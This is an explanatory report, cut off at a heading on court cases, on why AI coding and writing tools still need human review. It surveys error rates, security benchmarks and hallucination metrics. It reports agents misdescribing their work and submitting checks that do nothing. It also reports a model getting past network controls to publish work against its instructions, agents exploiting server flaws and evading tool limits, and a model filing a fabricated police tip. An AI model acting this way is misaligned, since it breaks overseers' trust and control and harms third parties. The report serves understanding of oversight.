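# Why AI coding and writing tools still need human oversight, and whether that will change

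## What do these tools do, and what does overseeing them involve?

AI coding and writing tools produce software code, reports, summaries and other documents from instructions in ordinary language. Since 2022 they have gone from finishing a programmer's half-typed line to carrying out tasks that would take a skilled person days. People still decide what the tool should make, correct it when it strays from the task, permit or refuse its riskier steps, check its output, and take responsibility for the result. Human oversight means all the work people do to make AI output fit to use.

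Nearly all of these tools run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text, including code, to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because code is a kind of text, the same model can write a payroll program or a letter to shareholders. The tools differ mostly in which files the model can read, which commands it can run, and how long it works before a person sees its work.

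### The kinds of tool

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 software developers, sorts coding tools into three generations. The oldest is autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, launched the first widely used version, Copilot, in June 2022. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion and is still, in practice, the person writing the program.

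Coding agents followed in early 2025. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps. Some agents work beside the developer, who watches the edits as they happen and approves them. Others take a task and submit a finished proposal. GitHub introduced one of these in May 2025. A developer assigns it a task as they would a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs tests and submits the result for review. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, can now work either way, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they want to watch.

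Writing tools are harder to sort. Some draft text from notes, and some summarize documents the user supplies. Others answer questions with citations. The software searches for relevant pages, the model writes an answer from them, and links appear beside the sentences. A link shows the reader where to look, but somebody still has to check whether the page supports the sentence. *AI in Science*, a Google-led study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also reported substantial demand for checking what the tools produce.

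### What the tools can do, and how much they write

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October the agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention.

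In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) on GitHub, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, took these figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its platform. The true share is probably higher, because the figures cover only the agents that GitHub could detect. They also don't measure how much of the code agents wrote, since a pull request may be large or small. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an independent count of public pull requests that carry an agent's mark, found a share of 32.5% in a sample running to late September.

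Surveys of developers give another range for how much code AI writes. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that the software company JetBrains found that 90% of developers use coding agents every week and that AI generates 47% of code. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* puts the share of merged code at about 30% across more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026, though this figure relies on developers' own guesses.

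Companies that make the models report the highest shares of AI-generated code. At Google, the share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, all of it subject to review by human developers, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that more than 80% of its merged production code was AI-generated, according to AI Brief (2026). Such claims need some care. When Anthropic's chief executive put an earlier figure at 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was closer to 50%.

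### A code change, from request to release

Suppose a town library's website lets two groups book the same meeting room for the same hour, so the library needs to change the site.

A member of staff writes in the project's issue tracker, a shared list of things to fix, that the site must reject any booking that overlaps with an existing one. This is *specifying*, which means stating what the output must do so that somebody can later check it. The statement is incomplete because it doesn't cover whether a booking that ends at three o'clock overlaps with one that starts at three. A person who knows the library would say it doesn't, since groups follow one another all day, but an agent without that knowledge has to ask or guess.

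The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where its edits cannot affect the running site. It records its edits in commits, which are reversible sets of related changes, each with a short description. The developer notices that the agent has greyed out occupied hours on the calendar page, but the underlying booking system would still accept a double booking. She tells the agent to make the booking system itself reject double bookings. Correcting an agent partway through its work is called *steering*, and it remains common on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully for OpenAI's researchers involved at least one human intervention.

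*Approving actions* means deciding whether an agent may take a step that could do harm or would be hard to undo, such as installing outside software or running a command on the live database to clear out the duplicate bookings. Unlike review, approval comes before the step, because reading the agent's work the next morning will not restore deleted bookings.

The next step is automated testing, in which programs run the code and check whether it gives the expected results. A test might try to book an occupied room and confirm that the site rejects the booking. The agent usually runs these tests itself and may well have written some of them, so a misunderstanding about three o'clock could appear in both the code and the test. The agent then opens a pull request. A developer reads the changes, tries them, and asks for revisions if something looks wrong. This is *reviewing*, which means judging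 finished output against the specification and against any requirements missing from it. Agents' changes tend to be broader. Rojas noted that about 87% of agent-started pull requests on GitHub touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

If the change is good, a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts, merges it into the main version. Later somebody packages the accumulated changes as a numbered release, and the public gets the new booking page. Current agents don't handle releases. In the map of software production that Demirer and colleagues drew up in May 2026, AI's role ends at the pull request.

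If the new page then turns away a legitimate booking, someone has to take the complaint, undo the change, and explain to the library what went wrong. *Answering for the result* covers these duties and the decision to accept the work. A developer can have an agent write all the code and still be responsible for the result.

### A report, from brief to publication

The same library now wants a report for the town council on how residents use the rooms. The manager specifies it in a brief: which months, which rooms, how long, and whether a cancelled booking counts as use. A writing tool produces an outline. She steers by striking out a section on staffing that the council did not ask for, and the tool drafts the rest from the booking records. She has actions to approve if the tool can also send email or post to the council's website, but almost none if it only returns text.

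Reviewing the report is different from reviewing the code change. Software can confirm that a column adds up or that a link opens, but it has more trouble checking a sentence such as "demand has shifted towards evenings". That might be true of one room and false of the others, or true only because the library closed in the mornings for two weeks. Somebody has to check it against the records. The manager then signs the report, the council publishes it, and any correction to a figure goes out under her name.

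A published example has the same structure. In November 2026 the Swedish site Techkoll ran *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a news item about OpenAI's measurements of its own agents. A line under the headline states that AI wrote the item and names the human reviewer, Anders Stensiö, so readers know whom to write to about a mistake. The item lists its two sources, both OpenAI's own pages, and notes that the measurements are the company's account of itself. The line under the headline does not show which statements the reviewer compared with which source, and that information matters more for the item's accuracy than the reviewer's name.

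### Why the output needs a person

The simplest reason for oversight is that these tools often make mistakes. If an agent fails at most of the long tasks people give it, somebody has to catch the failures and finish the work. Better models reduce this burden because they fail at fewer tasks.

Better models do less to reduce the work of finding hidden errors. Suppose that 5 in every 100 code changes contain a serious fault and that nothing on the surface marks them out. A reviewer who wants to find all five must read all 100. If a better model cuts the number of faulty changes to one, the reviewer must still read all 100 to find it. Greater accuracy alone doesn't show reviewers where to look, but a test that fails on the faulty change would, and so would a confidence score that tracked the model's real accuracy. Without such a signal, people can stop checking only when missing a fault would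 be acceptable, and that depends on the work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, bases the amount of review largely on what happens when the code breaks, which may be nothing for a weekend project and a great deal for a system that handles customers' money.

The same tool can present both problems. Between August and mid-October 2026, by OpenAI's estimates in the EconoTimes report, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for trouble and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A team using agents to write serving code should expect to repair most of it, while a team using them to watch training runs can mostly rely on them but has to work out when it can't.

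A law, a contract or a publisher's policy may also require a person to be responsible for the output, however good it is. That requirement remains until someone changes the rule, though a better model may make the person's role a formality.

Specifying does not fit under any of these headings. A flawless agent would still need to learn from somebody whether the library allows back-to-back bookings. More capable models may infer such things from context, or ask sooner, but the decision is still the library's. People also still make the broader decisions at OpenAI, where they set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of what the company's agents write is high-level planning.

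### Less need for oversight, or less of it

In Demirer and colleagues' model, the AI output that counts at any stage of production is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the tool generates, *h* is the human time spent on review, and *φ* is the amount of output that one unit of review time can clear. If agents open 60 pull requests in a week and the team has 10 hours to review them at 4 an hour, then 40 get through and 20 wait. Better output raises *φ*. As *φ* grows without limit, the need for review vanishes, which is how they define full automation.

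The review time required is then *a*/*φ*, which can rise even as the tools improve. Suppose an hour of review clears twice as many pull requests as before, while the number of agent-started pull requests grows sixfold, as it did on GitHub between March and September 2026. Each pull request then takes half as long to review, but the total review time triples. The assumed doubling may be optimistic, since Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that review times, revision requests and reviewers' comments all increased with the use of agents.

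Another assumption in the model is that unreviewed output is worth nothing, but in practice a team can merge code that nobody has read. Osmani cites measurements by Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers and found that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani thinks nobody chose this; reviewers could not keep up with the volume. He also points out that Faros sells products to the same teams, so the exact size of the increase deserves some caution, but the pressure on reviewers is plausible. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, according to Fortune (2026). A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have about 18 minutes for each of the 27.

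People may therefore be spending fewer hours on review because the models make fewer mistakes, because automated tests catch more of them, or because people have stopped checking. Telling these apart requires counting escaped errors, the ones that pass every check and reach users or readers. If review time falls and escaped errors per change do not rise, the need for oversight has probably fallen too, but if they rise, the team is doing less oversight than its work requires.

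## How often is AI-written code wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for AI-written code range from under 5% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers count different things. The lowest rates are for changes that a project accepted and then had to repair within a month. The highest are for programs, written for tasks that researchers chose for their difficulty, that don't work or are vulnerable to a known kind of attack. Rates in between are for changes that pass every automated test but that maintainers would still send back.

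### Kinds of error, and what tests reveal

An agent could get the library's double-booking fix wrong in at least six ways, and automated tests expose some of them much better than others.

| Kind of error | Example | What tests can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | The site refuses a booking that starts at three because another ends at three | The fault, if somebody wrote a test for back-to-back bookings |
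| Breakage elsewhere | The agent alters a shared date function, and reminder emails go out a day late | The fault, if the reminders have tests and somebody runs the full set |
| Security flaw | Anyone who changes the number in a web address can read another group's booking | Usually nothing, unless a test imitates an attacker |
| Breach of project conventions | The agent writes its own overlap check although the project already has one | Formatting slips and some style rules, but seldom duplication or poor design |
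| Misreported work | The agent's summary states that all tests pass, but the agent never ran them | The false claim, if somebody else runs the tests |
| Action beyond the task | The agent deletes the duplicate bookings from the live database | Nothing, as a rule, because tests examine the code and not what the agent did while writing it |

Tests are best at catching wrong behaviour and breakage, since both produce a wrong result when the code runs. Even for these errors, a test covers only the cases its writer thought of.

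Security flaws are harder to expose because the program does everything its legitimate users want. The library's staff could use the booking page for a year without noticing that a stranger can read every reservation. Breaches of convention do no immediate damage either, but they cause problems later, when a developer fixes a fault in one copy of the overlap check without knowing there is a second.

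When an AI tool misreports its work, its other errors are harder to find, because a reviewer who trusts the summary may not look in the right place. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier research which found that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an audit of 120 failed attempts at security tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often finished by blaming the computing environment when it could have checked by running the project's build scripts. GLM-5.3 submitted safety checks that no part of the program called. Those checks look reassuring, and a reviewer has to trace how the program runs to discover that they do nothing.

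### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often project maintainers would accept AI-written fixes that pass automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, then writes a fix. An automated grader runs tests on each fix, and the model's score is the percentage that pass.

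Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, without telling them who wrote each change. The maintainers either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave their main reason.

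The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Someone on the same project had already approved every one of those changes, so a rejection in this study doesn't always mean the change was faulty. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%. Changes that failed the automated tests counted as rejections. This seems fair, because when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

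After the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI-written changes was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated score. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, so about ten points of that gap reflect strictness that maintainers also applied to human work.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half of what the automated grader gave them. The gap looks larger when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon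 was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Those two numbers are less reliable than the rest because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length to estimate the time horizon precisely.

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes were long-winded or ignored the project's standards, problems that METR groups under code quality. Some fixed the issue but broke other code. Others did not properly fix the issue.

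The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where code that passed the tests didn't do what it was supposed to. With Claude Opus 4, much of the work that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

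METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining quality problems. Other features of the study may have affected the result in either direction. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run alongside a review, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The fixes were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines.

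The study's age is a bigger limitation. Its newest model dates from September 2025, and there seems to be no replication with later models. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstated how much of these agents' work a project would accept, but a team can't use it to estimate the gap for an agent released this autumn.

### What feedback changes

On GitHub, agents do get feedback. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agent acts on reviewers' comments and its work comes to match what they expect. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 of agents' pull requests to popular open-source projects, 364 of them merged, to see how often reviewers step in.

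In 56 of the merged cases (15.4%), a reviewer sent the work back with comments or corrected it. These interventions commonly concerned missing tests, settings for the automated checks, or the project's own conventions, rather than the code's core function. In another 288 cases, the record shows no revision after feedback and no correction by a reviewer. The rate varied widely between tools, with reviewers intervening in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub Copilot and 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues attribute this partly to the projects, some of which have stricter review habits.

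So METR's finding is best read as a measure of first drafts. Some of the work its maintainers rejected would have needed only a round of comments, though that would have taken a reviewer's time.

Peralta and colleagues also show why a project's rejection rate is a poor measure of how often AI-written code is wrong. Of the 353 rejected pull requests they read, 126 (35.7%) showed clear signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, because the problem was already fixed, a newer change had replaced the pull request, or the discussion had gone quiet. The researchers could find no reason in the record for the remaining third.

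### Faults that surface after the merge

A fault in a merged change is one that the project's checks missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often someone later had to fix such a fault. They collected 6,774 merged pull requests by five AI agents in 891 popular repositories, from December 2024 to July 2025, and compared them with 5,044 pull requests that people wrote for the same repositories at around the same time.

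For each pull request, the researchers searched for a later one that merged within 30 days, was labeled a fix and edited at least one of the same files. This search also catches unrelated changes, because busy files change often, so two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and marked the cases where the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the remaining pairs. One of the researchers checked a fresh sample of the pairs the model had marked as repairs and agreed with 90% of them.

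Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Over a shorter period that allows comparison with people, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because these fixes are rare, this means an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely to need one, though the true difference could be slight or more than double.

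The same agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, and people wrote 27.4%. The study records who submitted each fix, not who found the mistake, so a developer may well have found it and told the agent to fix it.

Very little about a change at the time of the merge predicted whether it would need repair. The clearest predictor was the number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix, even when both touched the same number of files. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to spend extra time on changes with many commits.

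The 4.5% is closer to a minimum than to a full count. The method misses faults that somebody repaired in a different file, after 30 days, or as part of a larger change, as well as faults that nobody has found. The figure also covers only agents from early and mid 2025. It does not contradict METR's much higher figure of "roughly half", because METR's maintainers judged the models' proposals as they came and could object to style, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues began with changes that projects had already accepted and counted only faults that somebody fixed within a month.

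Vendors of review software publish higher counts. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, found an average of 10.83 issues in each AI-generated pull request and 6.45 in each human one, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*. The AI-generated pull requests had 1.75 times as many logic and correctness errors and 1.4 times as many critical issues, but fewer spelling mistakes. CodeRabbit profits if readers find these figures alarming. An "issue" can also range from a dangerous fault to a misspelt comment, so the totals are not bug counts. The comparison between the two groups is more informative than either total, and it is consistent with the follow-up study.

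### Security flaws

The strongest 2026 evidence on security comes from benchmarks that attack the finished program instead of inspecting its code. Wu and colleagues built one from 150 real vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. They removed the vulnerable code from a project and had an agent rewrite it from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, 450 in all, in which the agent rewrote a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded.

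In October 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of attempts, depending on the agent. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing code that both worked and withstood the attack, but it succeeded in only 25.1% of attempts. The other five succeeded in 16.4% to 24.7%. A user who accepted the code because it worked would usually have accepted the vulnerability too.

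In one example, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file that lets users import data from an uploaded archive. It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote its own test script, which by the end ran 33 checks. The script exposed a fault in how the code handled damaged archives, and the model fixed it. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests.

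The problem was a single call to a library that reads YAML, a common format for structured data. By default, the library lets an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates, which an attacker can abuse. The library also has a safe mode, which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used. None of Kimi K3's 33 checks could have exposed the difference, because they used only the harmless files an honest user would upload.

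Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects with complicated fixes, then gave priority to the most severe types. Every task is also set at a point in the code where earlier developers had made a mistake. The 25.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary AI-written code is secure. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since developers introduced the original flaws and no human programmers attempted the tasks. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model ranked in the middle of those tested.

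The results by type of flaw are more useful to a developer deciding where to look. Agents did best on memory safety, which means keeping a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at those tasks both worked and withstood the attack. The usual defence is a check on the size of the input, which careful programmers include without being told. Agents did worst on information exposure, at 0.7%. The right code for those tasks depends on an unwritten policy, such as which details of a booking a visitor may see. A reviewer who knows what the library should keep private can spot that kind of flaw, and a test can catch it once somebody has stated the rule.

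Wu and colleagues tested whether asking for secure code helps by adding one sentence to every task for four of the agents. Three improved by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. The reminder takes so little effort that any team should use it, but more than half of the tasks still ended in broken or insecure code. *SecureForge* (May 2026), which used a different method, found that vulnerability rates stayed above 13% even when the prompt asked for secure code and included guidelines from a code-analysis tool.

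Shorter tasks give lower rates. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, none from Anthropic, on 119 tasks that each require writing a single function. They collected 100 answers per task from each model. Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every task involves an operation with some security risk, so these rates are again higher than a team should expect across all its code.

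Newer models in that study were safer overall, but a few mistakes were almost as common as before. Nearly every model wrote code that copied users' messages into a program's log without removing line breaks. A user can then forge a log entry by typing a line break followed by made-up text, which matters if the library later uses the log to find out who cancelled a booking. Some newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often let numbers grow too large for the space reserved for them, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost never done. A team that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that its old security checks are unnecessary.

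*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an analysis of 7,703 files that carried an AI tool's name in public GitHub repositories, which detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for published code, but an attacker may be unable to reach some of those weaknesses, and the figure excludes any that the analysis could not detect.

A team also can't take its own error rate from any of these studies, because the rate depends on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one case and less secure in the other. The share of secure solutions was 35.4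 percentage points lower on average when that code was less secure. In a second set of tasks, the agent wrote a new application next to finished ones that it didn't need. Insecure code in the finished applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average. The danger seems greatest when an agent extends code that already contains a similar flaw.

### Actions beyond the task

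Most of the cases that the two largest American developers described in 2026 were less dramatic than deleting live data, the obvious fear with an agent that can run commands. Many involved an agent that met a restriction and kept going.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was improving a method for training small language models as part of a public competition. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules called for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the competition's rules, got past the controls that should have blocked its access to the outside world, and published the work. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same controls.

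The model's code was good, and other competitors later used the method. A reviewer who judged only the output would have considered it a success.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of those was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. Its low severity was partly luck, because the command timed out before it took effect.

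In October, Anthropic published its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Both companies describe examples rather than rates, and many of the examples come from tests or an experimental model, so they can't show how often an agent oversteps in ordinary programming work.

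A false tip sent to Philadelphia police shows how hard it is to forbid unwanted actions in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used the police department's form to send a tip it had made up.

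The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The tip was dated July 18, and Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

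## How often is AI-written text wrong, and in what ways?

Writing tools make fewer factual errors than they did a year ago, but error rates vary widely between tests. In tests from 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI made no factual errors on one set of election questions, while nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to another set contained at least one. Invented court cases, the best-known kind of error, seem to be getting rarer. Readers take much longer to find a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

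### What a factual benchmark counts

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the second has also given its user 40 false answers.

For this reason Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of what models can recall about law, health, software and other fields, has three scores. Let *c* be the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, *w* the percentage it answers wrongly, and *u* the percentage it declines or only partly answers. Then:

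- accuracy = *c*
- hallucination rate = *w* / (*w* + *u*)
- net score = *c* − *w*

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how many of its answers are false.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting had the best accuracy in the test, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate must therefore have been near 57%, meaning that when it didn't have the full answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

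Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They answered at most about four questions in a hundred wrongly, a third of Fable's number, but they also answered fewer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%, probably because it declined most of the questions. A team that checks every statement anyway may prefer Fable because it leaves fewer questions unanswered, but Gemini is safer for a team that checks lightly.

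Other benchmarks define the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) defines it as the share of all responses that are wrong, so Fable's result above would count as 12%, not 57%. Two older small models in that benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time. Their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, because Llama declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer. However, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40% of the questions, and a writing tool that did so would leave its user to do half the research.

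Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored barely above zero, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so December's 67 comes from a harder test. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the scores, since 86 models did almost exactly as well on the unpublished questions as on the published ones.

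How a person words a request also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked small open models about concepts that don't exist. The models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. These models are well behind the current leaders, but the pattern is useful to anyone who writes briefs. If the library's manager asks for a summary of the council's 2019 policy on room hire, and the council never had one, she has already implied to the tool that the policy exists.

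All of these benchmarks test a model's knowledge of the world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, where the output is wrong about the world, from faithfulness errors, where it conflicts with the user's documents or instructions. Changing 340 bookings to 430 when summarizing a library's records is a faithfulness error, and a high score on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model will avoid such errors.

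### Tests on news and voting

Benchmark questions usually have one short answer, while an answer about the news may contain dozens of statements. If each of 40 statements has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Error rates for whole answers can therefore look alarming even when nearly every statement is true.

In the largest test of AI news answers, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran the study with the BBC and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

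beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. That figure includes poor sourcing, so it isn't an error rate in the ordinary sense. According to the EBU's announcement, reprinted by Library Learning Space, 31% of answers had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

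The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC test published that February. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no follow-up seems to have appeared. All four companies have released new models since then, so the percentages describe products people no longer use.

In a comparable test in 2026, the evaluator Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The 90% figure depends heavily on which sources the evaluators consider acceptable, so the 36% figure is a better guide to how often the chatbots were wrong.

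Questions about how to vote have clearer answers, such as a date or an address. In October 2026 Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to a summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

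Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot handles election questions. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That objection fits NPR's separate test, which pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, better than it fits the logistics study.

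Claude's result contrasts with its strong showing on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests measure different things and used different products. A registration deadline may change after a model's training ends, so a chatbot has to find the current page and read it correctly, and recalling facts from training helps little.

The error rate also depends on the range of questions asked. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an article written by a language model, puts the rate over all the questions in the October study at 5.1%. The States United Democracy Center found that the share of election answers with a verifiable factual error fell from 8.2% to 0% for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to 0% for Google's AI between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates were incomplete for nearly 90% of queries about races for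 governor. A voter who reads such a list sees nothing false in it and may never learn that another candidate is running.

### What turns up in court

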